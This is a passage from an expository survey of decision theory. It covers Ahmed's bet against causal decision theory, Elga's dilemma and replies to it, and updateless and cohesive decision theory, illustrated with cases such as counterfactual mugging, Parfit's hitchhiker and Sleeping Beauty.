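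Lewis set backtracking counterfactuals aside in 1979 because, in McNamara's summary, only non-backtracking ones can show what an event causes. Fred's jump, for example, would not have caused a net to be there. The choice between the two kinds matters in Newcomb's problem because if the agent may reason "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and filled the box", a version of CDT built on counterfactuals recommends taking one box, just as EDT does.

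Lewis holds almost all of the past fixed, which requires him to allow a break in our laws of nature. On his account, the nearest world in which the agent acts otherwise matches ours until shortly before the act. Then a small "miracle", an event that breaks our laws, leads to the different act, and afterwards everything obeys our laws again.

Lewis's account has odd results, as the philosopher Cian Dorr shows with an example. Frank has spent his career correctly defending a deterministic law, and in a public debate Nancy maintains that the law has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have had an exception, and Frank's whole career would have rested on a mistake. Dorr prefers to keep the laws and let the past vary. On his view, if an agent had acted otherwise, the world's microscopic state would have been different all the way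 back, but its visible history would have been much the same.

### Ahmed's bet

In 2014 Ahmed turned this difficulty into an argument against CDT. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2. She is certain of determinism, and certain that she has no influence over the past. She must take one of these bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
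| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

If she holds P fixed, Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. If p is her probability that P is true, Bet 1 has an expected value of 11p − 1 dollars and Bet 2 has an expected value of 11p − 10 dollars, so CDT recommends Bet 1 whatever p is.

But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses a dollar. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar. Under EDT, Bet 1 is therefore worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, so she takes Bet 2. Kment agrees with this verdict in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* and compares Bet 1 to a bet that one is not taking that very bet. The case differs from Newcomb's problem in that nobody who takes Bet 1 ever collects the $10, whereas a two-boxer occasionally leaves with $1,001,000 because the prediction was wrong.

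However, Schwarz argues in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* that P, as worded above, may be within the agent's control. P implies that she takes Bet 2, so she can make P false by taking Bet 1. If P is within her control, CDT also recommends Bet 2. CDT gives the same recommendation if the bookmaker settles the bet by watching which one she takes, because the payoff then depends on her act and not on the past.

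To make trouble for CDT, P must concern the past alone. P could be the proposition that the world 10,000 years ago was in one of the states that lead to her taking Bet 2 under L, a particular system of laws in which she has great confidence. Winning the $10 is then possible, but only if L is false. Schwarz leans, without much conviction, towards Bet 1 in this version, because P is now in effect a prediction that she will take Bet 2. It would be good news if P were true, but she can do nothing about that, and Bet 1 is better either way. Kment and McNamara find Bet 2 clearly right. Anyone who already takes both of Newcomb's boxes will feel some pull towards Schwarz's view, so the bet alone is unlikely to convert a committed causal theorist.

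If we follow Dorr in holding the laws fixed and varying the past, the agent should take Bet 2, since P would have been true if she had taken it. Schwarz objects that taking the bet would not make P true. Nothing good would result from her act, so it is hard to see what is praiseworthy about it. This is the charge of wishful thinking again, now against a form of CDT.

### Elga's dilemma

Accepting Bet 1 is not the only drawback of causal decision theory, as Elga (2021) proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. If it were, a causal theorist could simply accept the bet. Elga considers two decision problems for the same agent, who thinks L is more likely true than false. In both, she can raise her hand or keep it down.

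In the first problem, raising her hand affirms L and keeping it down denies L. She cares only about affirming truths and denying falsehoods. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

In the second case, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that she raises her hand. She receives a large prize if H is true, and a small one if she keeps her hand down. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the truth of H in place of the full box, so a causal theorist should tell her to keep her hand down.

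Elga shows that no *suppositional* theory delivers both verdicts. Such a theory values an option by its average utility on the supposition that the agent takes it. EDT is suppositional, and so are the usual versions of CDT, which differ from it in how they carry out the supposition. Write P_up and P_down for her probabilities on the suppositions that her hand is up and that it is down. The proof comes down to this chain:

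P_up(L) ≤ P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not L)

The first step holds because, if her hand is up and L is true, H must be true. The Newcomb verdict requires the second step, because if supposing her hand up made H more probable, a large enough main prize would outweigh the small one, and she should raise it. The third step holds because, if her hand is down and H is true, L must be false. The first quantity, P_up(L), is her chance of being right in the first problem if she raises her hand, and the last, P_down(not L), is her chance of being right if she keeps it down. Raising it is therefore never the better choice, however confident she is of L.

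A similar argument shows why she cannot hold fixed everything she doesn't influence. Assume that the probabilities of H and L stay the same whichever act she supposes. If she supposes that her hand is up, L implies H, so L is no more probable than H. If she supposes that her hand is down, L and H exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. So the probability of L is at most one half, which contradicts her confidence in L.

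An evidentialist gives up the Newcomb verdict and has no further difficulty. Elga, a causal theorist, surveys several ways out and endorses none. One is to abandon suppositional theories for one like Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which gives both verdicts but faces its own counterexample.

### Probabilities that shift during deliberation

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) replies that Elga's proof compares the two problems at a single set of probabilities, but an agent's probabilities change as she deliberates. Under CDT, these changes can affect which option looks best, as they do in Death in Damascus.

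Fusco gives an example in which either choice seems right once the agent has made it. A woman lives in Hoboken, and a very good predictor has left her $10 there if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. Let q be her probability of going. Under CDT, going is worth about $15 × q and staying about $10 × (1 − q). If she starts out 75% confident of staying, staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. As she rides the bus towards Secaucus, q rises, and by the time she arrives, going looks better. Fusco holds that the prizes in Elga's first problem can likewise move the agent towards raising her hand, and the prizes in the second towards keeping it down. She would then act on different probabilities in the two problems, and the proof would not apply.

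One difficulty with this reply is that Elga's inequalities hold for any probabilities, including those the agent has when she finishes deliberating. Suppose that in the first problem she has become sure that she will raise her hand, and so is sure of L and H. To evaluate the alternative, she supposes that her hand stays down. Fusco grants that H does not depend causally on her act, and that H and L together rule out a lowered hand. If she keeps H, she must therefore suppose that L is false, in which case she is certain to be right if she keeps her hand down. Fusco says that the approach need not settle whether the past or the laws would have been different, but the calculation seems to require an answer.

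Decision dependence does not help with Ahmed's bet either. As the agent leans towards Bet 1, her probability for P falls, but the gap between the bets stays at $9. When that probability reaches zero, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth −$10. She takes Bet 1, expects to lose a dollar, and thinks that she would otherwise have lost ten.

### Options that the facts allow

Kment proposes a different rule for what to hold fixed. The agent should keep every fact that her decision does not causally affect, including both the past and the laws. Some options may then be impossible, and Kment has her evaluate each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it. With K for a full description of those facts, the value of an option is

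U(A) = Σ_K P(K | the unaffected facts allow A) × u(K, A)

In Ahmed's bet, the facts allow Bet 1 only if P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. They allow Bet 2 only if P is true, so Bet 2 is worth $1. The rule therefore recommends Bet 2. Kment also reverses the charge of wishful thinking, applying it to anyone who dwells on possibilities in which the unaffected facts are different, such as the possibility of winning $10 from Bet 1.

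In Newcomb's problem, the rule's recommendation depends on the agent's beliefs about determinism. The rule agrees with CDT if she is certain that the past and the laws of nature leave both choices open, and with EDT if she is certain that they determine her choice.

This creates an abrupt jump in what she should do. If she thinks that past facts make one choice 99.99% likely without settling it, she should take both boxes, but if she becomes certain that they settle it, she should take only one. Kment accepts the jump because her probabilities for what the boxes contain, given that the facts allow each option, jump in the same way.

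The consequences are wider for someone unsure about determinism. Suppose that she is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the predictor is 99% reliable whether or not determinism is true. If she gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the facts determine her choice, then under Kment's formula one box is worth about $502,500 and two boxes about $498,500. One box is worth more whenever that probability is above roughly 0.2%. Few people can be so sure that determinism is false, so a causal theorist who adopts the rule to escape Ahmed's bet will usually have to take one box as well.

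Joyce takes the opposite approach. According to Kment, Joyce argued in 2016 that if L is true, only one of the bets is open to the agent, so she faces no real choice. She should therefore deliberate only about the case in which L is false, and in that case Bet 1 dominates. Kment answers with another pair of bets. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. Someone who is nearly certain of determinism, but deliberates only about the case in which it is false, would choose the second bet, which is a strong objection to Joyce's defense of Bet 1.

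### Outcomes that would break a law

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), Sandgren and Williamson keep the counterfactual form of CDT but argue that some counterfactuals are irrelevant to deliberation. The agent ignores an outcome of an option if she is certain that the option could lead to it only by violating the actual laws. In Ahmed's bet, she therefore ignores winning Bet 1 and losing Bet 2. This leaves Bet 1 worth −$1 and Bet 2 worth $1, so she takes Bet 2.

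Kment devised a variant of the bet that defeats this rule. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Someone who takes Bet 1 can win only if the coin landed heads, so it is worth 40 cents. Someone who takes Bet 2 wins if the coin landed tails, so it is worth 60 cents. Both bets can now win or lose without breaking any law, so the rule excludes nothing. An agent who holds P fixed, with probability p, values Bet 1 at 0.6p + 0.4 and Bet 2 at 0.6p, and so takes Bet 1, the worse bet. The rule worked for the original bet only because the laws ruled out an entire outcome.

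In a later paper, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) discuss problems like the first of Elga's pair, where CDT tells an agent to deny Newtonian physics no matter how confident she is in it. They attribute this to the standard way of assessing counterfactuals, on which a true deterministic law would have been false if she had acted differently. Kment describes two of their repairs. One allows the nearest world in which she acts differently to be an impossible world with both our past and our laws. The other denies that betting on the laws is a genuine decision. According to Kment, neither repair gives the right answer to Ahmed's bet unless they combine it with the earlier rule, and the combination still fails in the coin case.

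### Letting the context decide

McNamara doubts that there is one correct list of things to hold fixed. The Frank and Nancy example suggests that we hold the laws fixed when they are the topic of conversation, and other things fixed in other conversations. On McNamara's contextualist version of CDT, a decision problem raises a question, and the agent holds its answer fixed as she supposes different acts. The possible answers must be causally independent of what she does, and each must be compatible with every option.

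In betting on the laws, the question is whether L is true, so the agent holds L fixed and bets on it. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so she holds the contents fixed and takes both boxes.

In Ahmed's bet, the agent could hold fixed the answer to either of two questions. The first is whether P is true, and holding that answer fixed favours Bet 1. The second is whether L is true and, if it isn't, whether P is. Holding that answer fixed favours Bet 2, because if L is true, Bet 1 loses a dollar and Bet 2 wins one. She can't hold both answers fixed, because P and L together leave her no way to take Bet 1. McNamara's solution holds fixed only what the two questions have in common, which here is nothing. The value of each bet then depends on her ordinary conditional probabilities, as in EDT, so Bet 1 is worth about −$1 and Bet 2 about $1.

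So the theory recommends Bet 2 and taking both of Newcomb's boxes, which is what many causal theorists want. The obvious worry is that the questions were chosen to fit the answers. "Is the predictor right?" would favour taking one box, so McNamara has to explain why that question doesn't count. It doesn't count because the agent's act helps to make the prediction right or wrong, so the prediction's accuracy is not causally independent of what she does. Her act has no such effect on L. This difference is principled, but it covers only these cases. Elga considers the general idea that what one should hold fixed varies with the context, and warns that it is not obvious how to apply it to problems that mix a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

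### Keeping both the past and the laws

The last reply changes the logic of counterfactuals. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, wants to say that if the agent had chosen differently, no law would have failed, and also that if she had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in the same way. Standard theories cannot allow both, because they accept the principle that if Q would have been true and R would have been true, then anything Q and R jointly necessitate would have been true. Under determinism, the same beginning and the same laws necessitate the same choice, so the principle implies that if she had chosen differently, she would have chosen the same. Gallow keeps both claims by rejecting the principle.

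Two bets show the advantage of holding both the laws and the past fixed. The agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. Bet A is clearly better. But on Lewis's account, someone who takes A must think that B would have come with a miracle and paid $11, and someone who takes B must think that A would have come with a miracle and paid nothing. Either way, B looks better. A second pair of bets, on how the universe began, raises the same problem for anyone who thinks the past would have been different. If neither the laws nor the beginning would have been different, A is worth $10 and B is worth $1 in both cases.

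Ahmed's bet is a harder test for this approach because the agent does not know in advance whether P is true. If the past would have been the same whichever bet she took, then P's truth value would have been the same too. Bet 1 would therefore still be $9 better, as long as the payoff follows from P and her choice in the usual way. Someone who rejects the combining principle could try to reject this inference about the payoff, but would need a reason to reject it here and not in Newcomb's problem, where the same inference supports taking both boxes.

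### Controlling what one does not cause

Some writers go further than saying that the past would have been different, and claim that an agent can control it. The computer scientist Gary Drescher argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that an act can be a sensible means to something it does not cause. Joe Carlsmith defends a similar claim in *Can you control the past?*, using a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. The twins are copies of one deterministic program and receive the same inputs, so if one writes a word on a whiteboard, the other writes it too, even if they are light years apart. Carlsmith concludes that you can write on a distant whiteboard instantly, which he finds extremely weird.

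In Carlsmith's example, the agent "controls" what her twin writes in the sense that whichever word she decides to write, the twin writes the same one. She sends no signal and alters nothing, so the word on the distant board does not change when she decides. The match also has to hold however she decides. A barometer reading goes with the weather, but that match fails once someone moves the needle by hand. The twins' match does not fail when one of them changes her mind, because the other changes hers in the same way. Unlike causation, this control runs in both directions, so the twin controls the agent's board exactly as much as the agent controls the twin's.

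A critic can agree that the boards will match, that any plan to write something different from the twin will fail, and even that the agent should cooperate with such a twin. Kment's rule implies that the agent should cooperate, since it is an unaffected fact that both run the same program on the same input. The two will therefore choose alike, and the agent does better if both cooperate.

None of this commits her to taking one box from a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Under Kment's rule, she should take both boxes if she is certain that the past leaves her choice open. If she agrees with Dorr that the past would have been different, she can add that the differences would have been microscopic and the opaque box would have contained the same amount of money. Or she can follow McNamara, take Ahmed's Bet 2, and still take both boxes.

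A defender of Carlsmith can ask why a tiny chance of a mismatch should change the agent's choice. Suppose that a cosmic ray makes one twin in ten thousand write the wrong word. The agent's prospects barely change under EDT, but a critic who cooperated only because a mismatch was impossible must now defect. She can avoid this reversal by defecting against the perfect twin too, saying, as Schwarz says of P, that the twin's cooperation would not come about as a result of her own. She may still call the relation between their choices "control", but she denies that it gives the agent a reason to act.

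## Updateless decision theory: choosing a policy before the evidence

EDT and CDT disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when she supposes that she takes a given action, but both have her update her beliefs on everything she has observed before she compares her options. UDT omits this update. The agent compares policies using the beliefs she had before she observed anything, then does whatever the best policy prescribes for her actual observation.

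According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the counterfactual mugging problem in March 2009, and Wei Dai published the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) that August in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

### The rule

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule out exactly. The agent is a program that receives an input x and returns an output. She has a list of other programs, each of which is a way the world might be, and some of them run her own program as a part. A history E describes how every program on the list runs from start to finish, and U(E) is how much she values that. M(π, E) is the probability of E on the supposition that she implements the policy π. The value of a policy is

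EU(π) = Σ_E M(π, E) × U(E)

She finds the policy π* with the highest value and returns π*(x). The sum does not include her input x. Wei Dai calls the source of M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and does not specify how it works.

A simpler form is enough for the problems below. Let w be a complete course of events, and let P(w | π) be its prior probability supposing that her procedure implements π. Then EU(π) = Σ_w P(w | π) × u(w).

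An agent who follows this rule still responds to evidence, because a policy can prescribe different acts after different observations. Wei Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores her answers. The policy with the best average score gives 1/2 for the first ball and 4/9 after one red ball, the same answers an updating agent would give.

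We can work out when the two kinds of agent must agree. Suppose that her policy makes no difference to how likely each observation is, and that her payoff after an observation depends only on what she does after that observation. The value of a policy then splits into separate terms:

EU(π) = Σ_x P(x) × E(u | x and π(x))

She can maximise each term separately, and the act that maximises the term for x is the one that looks best to someone who has just seen x. Updating and not updating can therefore lead to different acts only if one of the two assumptions fails. Counterfactual mugging violates the assumption about payoffs, and Parfit's hitchhiker violates the one about how likely the observations are.

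### Counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker

In counterfactual mugging, an honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this and that the coin landed tails, and must then decide whether to pay.

If the predictor is always right, the two policies are worth:

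Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

So UDT recommends paying. The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. If he is right with probability r about both payers and refusers, paying is the better policy whenever r is above 0.505.

An agent who updates on tails gives heads a probability of zero, and then paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. EDT and CDT both recommend refusing. Yet both would have recommended a binding promise to pay, had someone offered one early enough. LessWrong's article calls this dynamic inconsistency, and works out how the verdicts depend on timing if the predictor relies on a detailed scan of the agent:

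| When she can bind herself | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Bind herself to pay | Bind herself to pay |
| After the scan, before she learns how the coin landed | Bind herself to pay | Refuse |
| After she learns that it landed tails | Refuse | Refuse |

CDT's recommendation changes once the scan is made, because a later promise can't affect the scan. EDT's recommendation changes only when the agent learns the result.

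These verdicts assume that the agent is sure she is the real person and not the predictor's simulation. If she thinks she may be the simulation he runs after the coin lands heads, her answer might earn the $10,000. If she also cares about the real agent's money, paying becomes the better act once she gives that possibility more than about a 1% chance, even if she updates on her evidence.

Parfit's hitchhiker takes its name from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert with no money on her. A driver who reads people well will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once she gets there. Suppose her life is worth $1,000,000 to her and the driver is right 99% of the time:

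Pay on arrival: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

Refuse on arrival: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Once she is in town, UDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying costs $1,000 and cannot affect her rescue. EDT also recommends refusing, because she already knows that she is safe, so refusing would not be evidence that she is still in the desert.

The two cases differ in who gets the benefit. If 100 payers and 100 refusers are lost in the desert, about 99 payers and one refuser reach town. Nearly everyone who faces the driver's bill is therefore alive because she is the kind of person who pays it. In counterfactual mugging, only people whose coin landed tails pay, and none of them receives anything.

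### What changes when EDT ranks policies

The most damaging arguments against EDT in earlier sections involved agents who had already observed something. John had seen a red light, and the homeowner had opened a letter. In both cases, EDT's advice changes if the agent ranks policies using prior beliefs.

In XOR blackmail, if 1% of houses have termites, an owner's chance of having them before any letter arrives is 1% whether her policy is to pay or to refuse. A policy of paying costs her an extra $990 on average and gets her nothing, so EDT applied to policies recommends refusing. Payment and sound houses are correlated only among recipients, because the blackmailer selects recipients based on both. An agent who conditions on having the letter uses the probabilities for that group.

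The same goes for Torture, Isaacs and Levinstein's fair-coin case. The prior chance of torture is one half under either policy, and a policy of paying on red costs John $1.09 on average, so an updateless evidential agent would keep the money.

She also would not pay $1 in their Optional Newcomb case to avoid hearing what is in the opaque box. She plans to take one box whatever she hears, so hearing it cannot leave her worse off.

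EDT for policies still counts any correlation that exists between the agent's policy and the world before she observes anything:

| Problem | Fact she does not cause | Prior chance of that fact | EDT's choice of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The opaque box is full | 99% if she takes one box, 1% if she takes both | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | The twin cooperates | 99% if she cooperates, 1% if she defects | Cooperate |
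| XOR blackmail | The house has termites | 1% either way | Refuse |
| Torture | The coin landed tails | 50% either way | Keep the dollar |
| Baseball bet with a forecast | The Yankees win | 90% either way | Bet on the Yankees |

The last row is the earlier case in which a predictor tells the gambler whether her bet will win, and under EDT she bets on the Red Sox. Meacham (2010) observes in *Binding and Its Consequences* that an evidential gambler who could bind herself before hearing the forecast would bet on the Yankees every time.

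The smoking lesion is harder to place because the answer depends on what the lesion does. Suppose it influences smoking only by producing a craving, as in the population described earlier. The craving is then something the agent observes, and people's policies for what to do with or without a craving are unrelated to whether they have the lesion. Half of those with a policy of always smoking have the lesion, and so do half of those with a policy of never smoking. A policy of smoking is therefore worth 1,000 more, so the agent smokes, even if she is bad at noticing her own cravings. But if the lesion also affects which policy people adopt, for instance by distorting their reasoning, then policy and lesion are correlated in the prior, and EDT for policies will recommend abstaining if the correlation is strong enough.

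So Torture, the most convincing example for the wishful-thinking objection, no longer supports it. A critic can still complain that a policy gets credit for facts it does not influence, but now has to make that complaint about cases like the reasoning lesion, where the right answer is much less clear.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An evidential agent has a second reason not to update. Updating can make her count her evidence twice when several people, or one person at several times, will all make the same choice.

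In the Sleeping Beauty problem, suppose that the woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. At each waking she may accept a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses L dollars if it landed heads. Before the experiment begins, the policy of always accepting is worth

0.5 × (2 × $1) − 0.5 × L

This is positive as long as L is below $2. She should therefore accept odds of up to 2:1.

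Now let her update when she wakes. On one common view she should give tails a probability of 2/3, because tails leads to two wakings for every one that heads leads to. Under EDT she also reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at her other waking too, so the bet brings in $2 if the coin landed tails. Accepting is then worth

(2/3) × (2 × $1) − (1/3) × L

This is positive when L is below $4, so she will accept odds of up to 4:1. If L is $3, she expects to gain about 33 cents by accepting. But in 100 experiments with 50 heads and 50 tails, she wins $100 and loses $150.

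The second waking has entered the calculation twice, once when she raised the probability of tails and again when she credited her act with both bets. Either step alone gives the right odds:

| Longest odds she accepts on tails | Counts only this waking's bet | Counts every bet she will make |
|---|---|---|
| Gives tails a probability of 1/2 | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| Gives tails a probability of 2/3 | 2:1 | 4:1 |

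A causal theorist can update her probability of tails to 2/3 and count only one bet. An evidential theorist has to count both bets, because her act is evidence about the other one, so she has to give up the update. Becoming a halfer isn't enough, since the Dutch book described earlier works against halfers who follow EDT. UDT arrives at 2:1 without specifying what probability she should give to tails while she is awake.

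The same problem can arise without memory loss. Imagine 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. Each copy starts out 50% confident that some mathematical statement is true and cares about the group's total winnings. Each copy whose calculator shows "true" may bet, winning $1 if the statement is true and losing L dollars if it is false. If it is true, about 990 copies see "true" and win. If it is false, about 10 copies see "true" and lose. Under the 50% prior, betting is worth 0.5 × $990 − 0.5 × 10L, so the copies should accept odds of up to 99:1, which matches the calculator's 99% reliability. A copy who first updates to 99% and then adds up the group's winnings gets 0.99 × $990 − 0.01 × 10L, so she will accept odds of up to 9,801:1.

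The number of copies who see "true" already reflects how reliable the calculator is, so an agent who adds up the results for everyone in her position doesn't also need to update on seeing "true". An agent does need to update if she cares only about her own bet and doesn't take her choice as evidence about anyone else's.

### Two questions that divide the theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by their answers to two separate questions, which are how the agent supposes that she acts and whether she updates on what she observes. She can condition on her choice, intervene on it in a model of physical causes, or intervene on it in a model that also includes logical links between procedures. She can then either evaluate an act A in light of her observation O, or evaluate a policy π and ignore O. Combining the three answers to the first question with the two answers to the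 second gives six theories.

They compare these on Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In that version, the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box after seeing the million inside.

| Theory | It ranks options by expected utility given | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
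|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | A and O | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | do(A) and O | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updating FDT | do(A) and O, with logical links | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | π | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | do(π) | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | do(π), with logical links | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, the verdict depends only on whether the agent updates on what she sees. An agent who sees the million and updates takes it as given, so taking the other box too gains her another $1,000 under any of the three ways of supposing. She averages $11,000, because the predictor nearly always leaves out the million. An agent who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million averages $990,010.

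Updateless CDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor studied the agent's decision rule, so an intervention on that rule changes what the predictor found. Unlike the other updateless theories, however, it recommends defecting against a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because a physical intervention on the agent's rule leaves her twin's rule unchanged. Cooperation requires either the evidential or the logical link between the twins.

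Choosing a policy is not enough by itself. If the agent compares whole policies but takes the full box as given, the policy of taking both boxes still comes out $1,000 ahead. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that she must both rank policies and stop conditioning on what she has seen.

The predictor has to forecast how the agent would respond to seeing a particular thing. If it forecast only her act, it would fail when her rule was to take one box if and only if the million was missing. She would take both boxes if the predictor expected her to take one and filled the box, and only one if it expected her to take both and left the box empty. Any forecast of her act would therefore be wrong. Forecasting what she would do on seeing a full box avoids this problem.

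MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two theories seem to disagree only in disputed problems such as the smoking lesion. An agent can also learn the correlations that EDT needs by watching similar agents, whereas nobody yet has a method for measuring what a logical intervention would do. The updating versions of the two theories do disagree in XOR blackmail, where an owner who follows EDT pays.

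Wei Dai's own theory is hard to assign to one row. Wei Dai meant it to be evidential, and LessWrong's article places it closer to EDT than to CDT. MacDermott and colleagues would put it with FDT because it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion, but they add that the comparison is difficult because neither UDT nor FDT has a full formal definition.

### Cohesive decision theory

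Meacham, a philosopher, reached much the same idea while responding to a defence of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Their defence rests on a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. She values each piece by its size, so the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will lose Eden, which is worth 10 to her. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up at −9.

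Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne reply that the problem is Eve's inability to bind herself, not her decision theory. If she could bind herself, she could have settled on the first hundred pieces and stopped. Meacham answers that this only shows she would have been fine in a different situation. It would excuse her theory only if no theory could help an agent who cannot bind herself, and he constructs one that can.

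A comprehensive strategy s assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Write ic for her initial probabilities and iu for her initial utilities. The strategy's cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(s) = Σ_w ic(w : s) × iu(w)

where ic(w : s) is her initial probability for w on the supposition that she follows s. The agent should do what the best strategy prescribes for her present problem. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do at the outset.

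This is close to updateless EDT or updateless CDT, depending on how one reads "on the supposition that", but it lacks UDT's idea that the agent chooses for every process that computes what she computes. The evidential and causal readings differ when the predictor acts early. Meacham points out that a causal theorist who could bind herself would still take both of Newcomb's boxes if the prediction came before her birth, since nothing she could do would affect it. An evidential agent would bind herself to taking one box even then. Meacham also sketches a global version, in which the agent does her part in the best assignment of strategies to all possible agents.

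He admits that using the probabilities a person happened to start life with seems arbitrary, and prefers the ones she should have had with no evidence.

Cohesive decision theory has problems, some of which UDT shares. Its evidential version recommends leaving the visible $1,000 when both boxes are transparent. The theory also gives poor advice to a woman with a drinking problem who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects that she will drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going. It rates strategies as if she were certain to keep to them, which is reasonable for a program whose later outputs come from the same calculation, but not for her.

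### The known loss

The agent who pays in counterfactual mugging knows that the coin landed tails, that nobody will ever give her $10,000 for paying, and that nothing bad would happen if she kept her $100. The objection to paying is almost the reverse of the wishful-thinking objection. The one-boxer in Newcomb's problem expects to find a million dollars, whereas the payer expects nothing in return and pays for the sake of events she knows did not happen.

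Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says it is rational to take both boxes when they are transparent, because that guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, again because people who take one box end up richer.

The philosopher William MacAskill gave an example with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free, but she can see a live bomb in it that will kill her if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor placed the bomb because it expected her to take the right box, and would have left the bomb out if it had expected her to take the left. It errs once in a trillion trillion times. Judged in advance, the better policy is to take the left box even if she sees a bomb in it, unless she values her life at more than $10^26 ($100 times a trillion trillion). If she values it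 at less, UDT recommends that she take the left box, which saves her $100 but kills her.

More ordinary cases have the same form. In an example from LessWrong's article, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Suppose the theft costs her $10 and pursuing him would cost another $50. Standard game theory recommends letting it go, and so excludes any solution that relies on her carrying out the threat. But if Bob would steal only 5% of the time from someone who carries out her threats, and every time from anyone else, a policy of pursuit costs Alice $3 on average, while a policy of letting it go costs her $10. UDT recommends pursuit, provided that Bob responds to her policy.

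One defence appeals to what the agent would have endorsed beforehand. Following Skyrms, Meacham calls a decision rule *self-recommending* if, by the rule's own standard, its followers' behaviour is among the best strategies. EDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, since by its own standard it would be better to be someone who takes one box. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who knows that she will refuse on tails should be willing to spend almost $4,950 in advance to become someone who pays. It is odd to regard a way of deciding as correct if the agent would pay that much to stop using it.

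Opponents can accept all this because they distinguish binding oneself from deciding. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to taking one box before the prediction should do so. But on his account, this turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. If so, the advance calculation shows that an agent would do well to avoid a free choice on tails, but not what she should do if she faces one.

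Meacham thinks it is hard to argue that she is unreasonable to act on her initial probabilities, when she now has better ones, without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, the objection assumes that standard decision theory is right. If it means following the cohesive rule, the payer is being reasonable. She isn't ignoring her evidence either, since the strategy assigns an act to her present situation, which includes that evidence. He thinks the rule should be judged by whether its recommendations seem correct. That is fair, but UDT has a mixed record by this standard, because paying the driver seems right to many people who would never take the box with the bomb.

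MacDermott and colleagues make the more practical argument that an agent who never had the chance to commit herself can still act as she would ideally have committed to act, and will do just as well as if she had. With transparent boxes, someone who reasons this way on seeing the million will usually be seeing it because she reasons this way. The hitchhiker benefits similarly, but the payer in the mugging does not benefit once the coin has landed tails. She does as well as a committed agent who saw tails, but both lose $100.

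The arguments from endorsement and commitment support becoming updateless only from now on, with today's knowledge built in. Suppose an agent who has always updated decides today to change, and picks her new policy using her current beliefs. She will want to pay in any future mugging. But if she learned yesterday that a coin landed tails, and the predictor will ask her for $100 tomorrow because of it, paying is worth −$100 by today's beliefs, so she has no reason to include it in her policy. UDT with her original prior recommends paying there too, which needs some other justification. It is even less clear what the prior should contain if the predictor uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin.

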